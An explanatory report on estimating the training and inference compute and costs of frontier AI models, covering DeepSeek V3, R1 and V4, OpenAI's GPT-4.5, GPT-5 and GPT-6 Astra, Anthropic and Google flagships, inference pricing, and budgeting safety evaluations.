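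The sell-off made sense if DeepSeek had spent $6 million to do what had cost American companies billions, and if cheaper training meant that AI companies would need fewer chips.

Amodei accepted the $6 million as the cost of the run, but objected to comparing DeepSeek's final run with other companies' total spending. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its main model at the time, for "a few $10M's", and the billions in total spending had gone on chips, research and other models. DeepSeek had such expenses too. Amodei guessed that if DeepSeek really owned 50,000 chips, it had a third to a half as many as the major American AI companies, so its total spending was "not vastly different" from theirs.

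Amodei answered the second claim by arguing that developers spend their savings on better models. If a new technique halves the compute needed for a given result, a company can reach its old score on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million, or keep spending $10 million and get a better score. He expected companies to spend the same amount or more, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. He therefore found the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling". DeepSeek has since behaved as he predicted. In August 2026, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reported that the company was hiring, raising money and adding computing capacity.

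Amodei had an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and his essay argues for tighter American controls on chip exports to China. But his distinction between a run and a research programme doesn't depend on Anthropic's figures, since DeepSeek had made the same distinction in its own report.

### Comparing final runs

If "a few $10M's" means $20–40 million, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training run cost four to seven times as much as V3's. Comparing V3's $5.6 million with, say, $2 billion would give a ratio of more than 350.

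Part of the remaining gap comes from timing, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls every year. Amodei guessed that better algorithms, more efficient use of chips and better hardware together cut it about fourfold a year, so he expected a model as good as Sonnet to cost a third or a quarter as much by the time of V3. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of a twofold difference in cost. Multiplying four by two, he concluded that V3 would have been on trend even at one-eighth the cost of the American models of a year before.

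His own dates give a slightly smaller number. He put Sonnet's training seven to ten months before V3's. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. Doubling this for the difference in quality gives 4.5 to 6.3, which is close to the middle of the actual range of four to seven, so V3 is still roughly on trend.

The result depends heavily on the doubling, which is Amodei's judgment. V3 performed about as well as Sonnet in DeepSeek's tests, but Anthropic found Sonnet much better at real-world coding. Without the doubling, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts, by at most a factor of about three. The rate of decline matters less. With a threefold decline each year and the doubling, the expected ratio is 3.8 to 5.

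Even if V3 was only on trend compared with Anthropic's model, it was far more efficient than Llama 3.1 405B, the leading American open-weight model. Meta had released Llama five months earlier and trained it on a similar amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, Llama needed 2,448 billion FLOP per token, nearly ten times as much as V3, yet V3 outperformed it in DeepSeek's tests. A fourfold yearly decline would explain less than a factor of two over five months. Much of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design.

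### R1 and the second low figure

DeepSeek first disclosed what R1 cost to train in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on the model. The supplementary material put the cost at $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out. The figure confirmed what Amodei had written in January, that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap".

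This figure can also be reconstructed from chips and hours. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reported that the run used 512 H800s. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* gives about 198 hours for R1-Zero, an earlier version, and about 80 hours for R1 itself. At $2 per chip-hour, 512 chips for 278 hours cost $285,000, within about 3% of the published total. HyperAI Super Neural gives the number of chips as 648, however, which would bring the cost to $360,000. That number is most likely "64×8" with the multiplication sign lost, since 64 servers with eight chips each make 512. Most of the $294,000 went to R1-Zero, since R1's own 80 hours account for only $82,000.

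Some coverage repeated January's mistake with a figure one-nineteenth the size. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with Amodei's 2024 projection that a new model could one day cost more than $100 billion to build, and concluded that DeepSeek appeared to have "completely shot down" the projection. The $294,000 paid for one stage of training on top of a finished model, and Amodei was projecting the cost of future models much larger than R1.

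The Decoder found outside estimates of V3's cost ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Estimates can differ this much without contradicting one another if some cover the development of one model and others include the cost of a cluster or several years of research.

### DeepSeek's models of 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next major generation, in 2026. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times V3's pretraining compute. At V3's speed and rental price, the run would cost about $16 million, though newer chips or a different number format would change that. Epoch AI reports that compute for frontier models grows fivefold a year, which would have multiplied it by about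 ten over the roughly year and a half between V3 and V4.

The smaller version, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3 used. In DeepSeek's comparison before post-training, V4-Flash did better on most tests than V3.2, an updated V3 of the same size. It scored 68.3 to V3.2's 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, but 56.8 to V3.2's 63.9 on the programming test BigCodeBench.

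Counting pretraining operations captures less of V4's cost than of V3's. DeepSeek reported that V3's pretraining never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint, whereas V4's loss repeatedly jumped and the engineers had to rewind the run. They found a fix that slowed training by about 20% while it was active, and switched it on only after a jump. After pretraining, they used reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. Post-training made up 0.2% of V3's reported chip-hours, and applying that share to V4 would probably be a serious mistake.

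DeepSeek has released several models since the preview. It launched V4.1-Flash in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives its total size as 552 billion parameters, nearly twice that of V4-Flash, but the total isn't enough to estimate the training compute. DeepSeek says an October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, is faster and gives shorter answers (Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026). Later that month, TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) reported that the names of three V5 models had appeared in DeepSeek's published code.

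### Who could build such a model

The $5.6 million is a good estimate of what a team that already knew how would have paid to repeat V3's final run in late 2024. Thousands of companies and some universities could afford that, but far fewer had the knowledge. DeepSeek wrote its own training software, including low-level instructions for the chips, and had tested the design on earlier models. A company without that experience would have paid something closer to the $9–44 million in the table and needed reliable access to about 2,000 advanced chips for two months, plus more for experiments.

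DeepSeek described V3's design in detail, so another developer could skip many of the experiments, though it would still have to assemble its own training text. Reflection AI later pretrained Beam with almost exactly as much compute as V3, but used even more chip time for reinforcement learning, a stage that accounts for very little of V3's $5.6 million.

V3's price is a poor guide to how many companies can lead the field. On reasoning tests, DeepSeek itself placed V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best closed models. A developer that wants to overtake them has to pay for its own failed experiments and a larger final run, and it needs many chips for both.

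The smaller figures matter more for judging who can change a model's behaviour. Anyone can download V3 without spending $5.6 million to train it. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 took $10,000 of chip time, and turning V3 into R1 took $294,000. Both figures leave out staff and preparation, but a group that could never have trained V3 could afford that much computing. Safety measures added to an open-weight model during post-training therefore have to withstand people who can spend as much on removing them as the developer spent on adding them.

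## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: estimating models whose developers disclose little

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. It published no parameter count, token count or chip-hours for either, so an outsider can't repeat the calculations that worked for DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) still concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, a first in the GPT series. Some commentators took the smaller run as confirmation that adding compute had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Judging that claim requires an estimate of the run's compute and some idea of how else OpenAI was using its chips.

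### Chips, dates and dollars

Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's training run from the cluster, because it knew more about the chips and dates than about the FLOP. It based the number of chips on satellite images of Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another group's estimate. It thought the run probably lasted from May to September. Its low and high figures are 10th and 90th percentiles, and the middle column here is their midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

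| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Rental price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3 |
| Product | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |

The bottom row multiplies the extremes, which exaggerates the uncertainty. If the three errors are independent, the 80% range for the cost is about $205–750 million.

The same chips and dates give a middle estimate of 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with an 80% range of 1.4 to 4.7 × 10²⁶, assuming the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 30–50%. The middle estimate is about 12 times Epoch's figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵. The true number could be higher if OpenAI did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format, or lower if the run used only part of the site, since a satellite image shows only what a developer could have used.

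Statements by staff are often the only other direct evidence, and they tend to be vague. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI estimated from this that training used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range even though the remark is probably true.

### Price, speed and memory

A model's price per token limits how large it can be. Reading a million tokens takes 2N × 10⁶ FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and delivers 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. A developer that charges $5 per million input tokens can afford 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on them, enough for 3 trillion active parameters. If 80% of the price is profit, the limit falls to 600 billion. Price changes are also ambiguous. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4 and $5 for Claude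 Opus 4.5, which also produced output faster. A smaller model would explain both changes, but so would better chips.

Output speed is a clue to a model's size because the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory as they generate text. A server with eight H100s takes about 24 milliseconds to read all its GPU memory, so a dense model that filled that memory could run about 42 passes a second. But many systems guess several tokens ahead and check them in one pass, which can triple the speed a user sees. Spreading the model over more chips raises it further. An analyst who doesn't know the hardware or the software therefore can't infer much about the model's size from its speed.

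Memory limits a model's total number of parameters. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, compared eight-chip Nvidia servers, which hold 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, with the newer 72-chip NVL72 racks, which hold 14 or 20 terabytes. If half the memory stores parameters at one byte each and the other half holds users' working data, a server fits 300 to 700 billion parameters and a rack fits 7 to 10 trillion. A developer can spread a larger model over several servers, but it then runs more slowly or costs more. Nesov therefore expected OpenAI to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until it had enough racks, in mid to late 2026.

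Even if we knew a model's exact size, its training compute would remain very uncertain, because we can't infer the number of training tokens from price, speed or memory. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per active parameter and Reflection AI's Beam on about 1,000, so this ratio alone gives a fiftyfold range in training compute for a model of known size.

### Estimating compute from test scores

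When Epoch AI has no details of the hardware or the model, it estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the point on the curve that matches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch hid the compute of known models and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

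For GPT-4.5, the benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a quarter of the middle hardware estimate and less than half the bottom of the hardware range. The hardware figure is more credible. The largest model in Epoch's test used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 is well outside the range where anyone has checked the benchmark method. That method also assumes that a model performs about as well for its compute as the models used to fit the curve. If a developer uses a great deal of compute and gets a mediocre model, the method underestimates the compute.

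Estimates of training compute inferred from benchmark scores can't show whether GPT-4.5's extra compute improved its performance, because they already assume that more compute raises scores. Epoch AI warns users to leave such estimates out of any analysis of how scores depend on compute. It also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models like R1, because extra computation at inference raises their scores. GPT-5 can reason in the same way, so the method can't estimate its training compute either.

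### Why GPT-5's final run was smaller

Epoch AI gave no FLOP count for GPT-5 and instead argued from OpenAI's incentives. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new ways of training models to reason, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. It also cost far less, because post-training used so much less compute to begin with.

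Epoch illustrated the saving with round numbers, which aren't estimates of what the two models cost. Under the old methods, a developer might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training would produce an equally good model, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. In a footnote, Epoch put GPT-4.5's cost slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4, which is consistent with the $390 million calculated above. The tenfold saving on pretraining is rough, because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

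OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until the total matched GPT-4.5's compute. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the experimental compute and the training data. Every attempt at a task in reinforcement learning takes more compute with a larger model, and so does every experiment to find settings that work. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected something called GPT-5 since late 2023, with GPT-4.5 probably an earlier attempt at it.

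OpenAI may also have wanted to reduce the cost of serving users. Epoch was unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and taught a smaller one to imitate it. Nesov's memory argument gives this motive more weight, because a model that fitted OpenAI's existing servers could reach far more users. Both accounts imply a smaller GPT-5, and the public evidence isn't enough to distinguish them.

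### Spending on everything else

While the final run shrank, OpenAI's total R&D compute grew. Epoch put spending on it at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, including final runs, based on projections reported by The Information, a technology news site. The 2024 projection included $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", which looks like one year's share of a larger purchase. Epoch assumed that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years, which makes the purchase $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading it over four years, the 2024 total would be $7 billion, and the increase in 2025 would be 29% instead of 80%.

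A later estimate gives some support to the 2025 figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that it split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. This implies a 2025 budget of about $16.7 billion, with about $8.3 billion for each use, which is close to the projected $9 billion.

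At $390 million, GPT-4.5's training run would be about 8% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research. A run of the same size in 2025 would have been about 4% of that year's spending, so OpenAI could halve or double its final run without changing its total R&D compute much.

### Whether scaling had ended

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* traces how the idea that scaling was dead took hold. It made headlines in autumn 2024 because companies were reportedly getting too little from larger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5 then disappointed many users. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believed that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller ones. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times the compute of the one before, a pattern that would have put GPT-5 at around 10²⁷ FLOP.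 GPT-5 instead used less compute than GPT-4.5, which seemed to confirm the headlines.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 can't show that scaling has ended, because the two models differ in training method as well as in compute. Evidence for that would be a larger run of the same recipe that failed to improve on a smaller one. GPT-4.5 is closer to such a test, but its modest gain over GPT-4 isn't clearly a failure. Under the 2020 scaling law, in which doubling compute lowers loss by about 3%, a twelvefold increase lowers it by only about a tenth, which users may find disappointing at that price. xAI's Grok 4 had a similar reception, since it used more pretraining data than any earlier model without being markedly better than GPT-5. Both cases support the weaker claim that a big run may not always be the best use of money.

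OpenAI also didn't have the chips for a hundredfold increase. You estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, when the company had about 500,000. Using around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said, because OpenAI also needed them for users and experiments. Epoch later put OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 lower, at the equivalent of 386,000 H100s. That capacity reached 1.7 million by the end of 2025, after quadrupling in each of two years. At that pace, a developer that always devotes the same share of its chips to a run can train a model with 100 times the compute about every 3.3 years, but GPT-5 came out less than two and a half years after GPT-4.

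### GPT-6 Astra and Epoch's prediction

In September 2025 Epoch predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute after eight months. After that, developers could not sustain the same growth rate without multiplying their total training compute. Epoch warned that shortages of training data, or of tasks for reinforcement learning, might be harder to overcome than it expected.

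OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company called it the product of its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman gave the same number and declined to discuss the model's size or architecture.

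The type of GPU matters as much as the number. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they were Grace Blackwell chips, the kind used in NVL72 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each. Each GPU has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, two and a half times an H100's. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) gives the right unit in its headline, but the article's text refers to 100,000 "server racks". That would be 7.2 million GPUs, or about ten times the total computing capacity Epoch estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Comparing a figure with the developer's total capacity is a quick way to catch such mistakes.

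At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of these GPUs deliver 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. Their total would pass the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 after 30 days and the top of its 80% range after 54. *GPT 6*, an unofficial fact sheet, dates the start of training to about January 2026 and the end of pretraining to about July. At that rate, six months of training would take 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and three months would take 7.8 × 10²⁶.

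Epoch's prediction was therefore very probably right. It would be wrong only if the full cluster ran for much less than two months and OpenAI used "largest" to mean the number of GPUs rather than total compute. You had also forecast that nobody would complete a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Astra's cluster could complete one in 116 days, so this forecast may have been too cautious. It is unclear how much of the run was pretraining, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also describes large investments in reinforcement learning and alignment.

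OpenAI launched a model trained on NVL72 racks in the second half of 2026, which also fits Nesov's expectation about timing. Whether Astra has far more parameters than GPT-5 is unknown.

### Claude Mythos and Gemini 4

Even the number of chips used to train Claude Mythos, which Anthropic first previewed in spring 2026, is a guess. By late 2025 Amazon had installed about 500,000 Trainium 2 chips in a cluster for Anthropic. One analyst might assume that a third of them trained Mythos for three months at 30% utilisation. Another might assume that Anthropic could spare 300 megawatts for one run, enough for about 300,000 of the chips, and that utilisation was 40%. For Google's Gemini 4, the main public constraint is Google DeepMind's total capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch puts at 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The last row of the table assumes that one run used a quarter of that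 capacity.

| Model | Assumed hardware, running for 90 days | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs at 40% of 16-bit peak | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Claude Mythos, from a share of the cluster | 167,000 Trainium 2 chips at 30% of 8-bit peak | 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Claude Mythos, from electricity | 300,000 Trainium 2 chips at 40% of 8-bit peak | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Gemini 4 | 250,000–640,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of 16-bit peak | 0.8–2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

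The two figures for Mythos differ by a factor of 2.4. The number of chips accounts for a factor of 1.8 and utilisation for the other 1.3. Anthropic's total capacity doesn't help to choose between them, because the two assumed chip counts would take up about 9% and 17% of Epoch's median estimate for the end of 2025, 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and both shares are believable. Lower utilisation might close the gap. DeepSeek reached only 17% of its chips' 8-bit peak with V3, and at that rate 300,000 Trainium 2 chips would deliver 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost the same as the lower estimate.

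Both calculations also assume three months of training, so their agreement on the duration isn't evidence for it. If training took five months, both estimates are too low by the same factor. The Gemini estimate is even weaker, because the choice of one quarter is arbitrary and a tenth would be just as easy to defend. For comparison, in mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. If the hardware assumptions are roughly right, these estimates place all three flagships at or above that scale, but they aren't precise enough to rank them.

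It is also becoming less clear what such a total should include. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its data. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant part in supervising its training. Counting only the final run could leave out the compute those supervising models used.

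### Which models deserve scrutiny

In August 2025, ranking OpenAI's models by final-run compute would have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Legal thresholds based on training compute have the same problem. Even before GPT-5, the largest models often weren't the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

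Post-training can also change what a model can do without a new pretraining run. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't count releases built on the same base model separately. This is sensible for counting large runs, but a safety team that tested only new base models would miss much of the progress from reasoning training since 2024.

Overall capability scores are also incomplete, because the model with the highest score may not lead in every area. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that Astra led Epoch's overall capability index in September 2026, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. A researcher worried about AI systems that write and run code would have had reason to look at Fable 5.1 first, however large Astra's training run was.

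Total R&D compute is a better guide to which developers to watch, because it includes the experiments that produce new training methods. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes serving users. A developer with that budget can release a much more capable model after a modest final run. It still makes sense to test a model early if its final run is large, but not to delay testing because the run is small.

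## Inference budgets: what running a model costs and what it buys

A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model. Reasoning models have raised this cost because they may write thousands of reasoning tokens before they answer. A model can often do more when its users spend more on inference, so a test with too small a budget can miss an ability the model has.

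### What sets the cost of a token

The number of operations needed per token sets a lower limit on the cost of running a model. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, so a token takes about 64 billion FLOP. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks can perform 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which would be enough for 11 million tokens a second. Real systems produce far fewer because the chips also have to fetch data from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the shortfall for this model on this rack.

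A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole input in parallel and stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. During decoding, it writes the output one token at a time, and for each new token the chips must read the parameters and the KV cache from memory. At four bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read in 0.87 milliseconds.

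Batching, or serving many users together, spreads this cost because the chips can read the parameters once and write the next token for everyone. Epoch's simplified model ignores most inefficiencies and assumes requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. With 100 users, the rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, it writes about 667,000, so each token costs a sixth as much. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic takes longer than reading memory, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. With 25,000 input tokens per request, the chips reach this limit at about 130 users.

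Reading and writing a token take similar amounts of arithmetic, but writing is more expensive. With 869 users, the rack spends about 1 millisecond per user reading 8,000 tokens (prefill) and 1.5 milliseconds writing 1,000 (decoding). If it did the two steps one after the other, a written token would take 12 times as long as a read one. In practice the rack overlaps them, using the arithmetic units for one user's prefill while memory is being used for another's decoding.

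Epoch checked its model against 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. These rates give 400,000 output tokens a second for short requests. The table scales that figure to longer requests using Epoch's worldwide totals, and assumes that each GPU rents for $4 an hour, which comes to about 8 cents a second for the rack.

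| Tokens in each request | Output tokens per second, one rack | Cost per million output tokens, including reading the input |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 400,000 | $0.20 |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 120,000 | $0.67 |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 10,000 | $8 |

These costs are for a rack that is always full. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, charges $4 per million output tokens and also charges for input.

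Most of the fortyfold difference between the top and bottom rows comes from the longer input, which gives a long request 14 times as many tokens in total. The remaining factor of about 2.8 comes from attention and the KV cache, which grows from 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens to about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000. The effect of long contexts varies with a model's design. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the wait for the first token grew with the square of the input length for GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

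Context length matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. Each step usually takes the whole history of the task as input. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, its context ends at 200,000 tokens, but the contexts of all the steps add up to 10.1 million. With 200 steps the total is 40.2 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

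*AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were earlier context being reread. Providers can avoid recomputing this context by keeping the KV cache between steps, and they charge less for cached input. But the cache still takes up memory, and SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations force providers to move some of it from the GPUs to slower storage.

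### Budgeting an evaluation

Suppose a safety team wants to test a model on 500 tasks, with 10 attempts at each, and expects an attempt to use a million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the budget is:

500 × 10 × 1 million = 5 billion tokens, or $50,000

The price is the least certain of these numbers. If all five billion tokens were output, the evaluation would cost $20,000 with Kimi K2.6 and $150,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which charges $30 per million. But an agent's tokens are mostly cached input, and DeepSeek's off-peak rate for cached input to V4.1-Flash is $0.003 per million, so five billion would cost $15. Before asking for money, the team should run a few tasks and count how many tokens of each kind the model uses.

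A team with only $5,000 could cut the number of attempts, tasks or tokens by a factor of ten, but any of these cuts could hide a capability. Suppose ten of the 500 tasks test a dangerous skill, and the model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at them. With the full budget, the team makes ten attempts at each of these tasks, or 100 in total, and expects about five successes. The chance of seeing none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, but it rises to 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, if the team makes only one attempt per task.

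Testing a random tenth of the tasks isn't much better, because the sample would miss all ten dangerous ones about a third of the time. Cutting the limit on each attempt to 100,000 tokens could be worse. If the model needs 300,000 tokens to finish one of these tasks, it will fail no matter how many times the team repeats the attempt. The team would then report that the model lacks a skill that anyone might discover by paying $3 for a longer attempt.

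### What more inference buys

On many tasks, a lower token limit reduces the score without bringing it to zero. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies the effects of scaling AI, estimated the size of this effect in October 2025. He used two charts OpenAI had published of scores on AIME, a mathematics contest, for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Ord found similar gains for several other models and tests, though some levelled off earlier. At this rate, cutting tokens tenfold lowers the score by about 30 percentage points, so a model that scores 50% with a million tokens might score 20% with 100,000.

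Ord mainly wanted to compare this with reinforcement learning. In the other chart, using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from the same increase in inference compute. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore raised the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference. Later models fitted the pattern. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3.

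Reinforcement learning was nevertheless a bargain while it used little compute. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by about 9%. The developer can then get the same results with a third of the tokens, which saves money on every answer. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over and that developers would have to rely more on inference, which they pay for with every use. Much of the improvement in the first reasoning models already came from writing about 30 times as many tokens, while their extra training cost about 1% as much as pretraining.

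The evidence for this argument is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, so Ord had to infer the scale, and no other company had published comparable training curves. There has also been little time to test his forecast. In early 2026 he expected a slight slowdown that year and a clearer one from 2027. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's overall capability index in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. So a slowdown isn't visible on that measure yet.

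Ord has a related concern about agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks agents can complete by how long those tasks take people. Ord expected this measure to keep rising partly because developers were spending more on inference, which the measure leaves out. If a new agent can do a two-hour job instead of a one-hour job but uses four times as much compute, the cost per hour of human work has doubled. This is plausible because agents reread their context, though caching and falling prices push costs down. A critic objected that a two-hour task may be worth more than twice as much as a one-hour task, in which case companies could afford costs that rise faster than task length.

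### Trading training for inference

Extra inference can also let a smaller training run match a larger one. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates how much inference it takes to make up for a given reduction in training compute. Ruiloba Portilla did the work during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed international limits on training compute. He wanted to know whether developers could use inference to get around those limits. He grouped published test results by the model's training compute and the number of tokens it used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

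His headline result is that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. His example uses GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. But these token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25. Both 1.2 and 1.4 are within the range of one to two orders that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated earlier.

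The token counts are totals for the whole test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each model answered every question once, the smaller-run models used about 8,100 tokens per question and the larger-run models about 560.

Counting tokens also overstates the extra compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If the developer follows Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model with 91 billion parameters, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces one with 289 billion. Each token from the smaller model takes about a third as much compute, so fourteen times as many tokens take only 4.5 times as much inference compute, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude more. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that token counts are a less precise proxy for compute when models differ in compute per token.

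Whether the trade saves compute overall depends on how much the developer will use the model. Here, the smaller run saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training but adds about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to each answer, so the extra inference cancels the saving after about 8 billion answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number within weeks and would do better to train the larger model. A group that wants to solve a few thousand hard problems would save compute with the smaller model, provided that model can reach the required level.

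Inference has diminishing returns. Ruiloba Portilla compared models by half-year of release and found that in every period, scores rose more slowly as token use increased, then levelled off. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and, on most tests, could benefit from using more. The gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend from one period to the next. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every level of token use, so the best results required large amounts of both training compute and tokens.

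The exchange rate varies with the task as well. OpenAI released two open-weight models together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used nine times as much compute to train the larger one. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more. Each gain is a slope between only two points, the model's low and high effort settings, so the exact ratios mean little.

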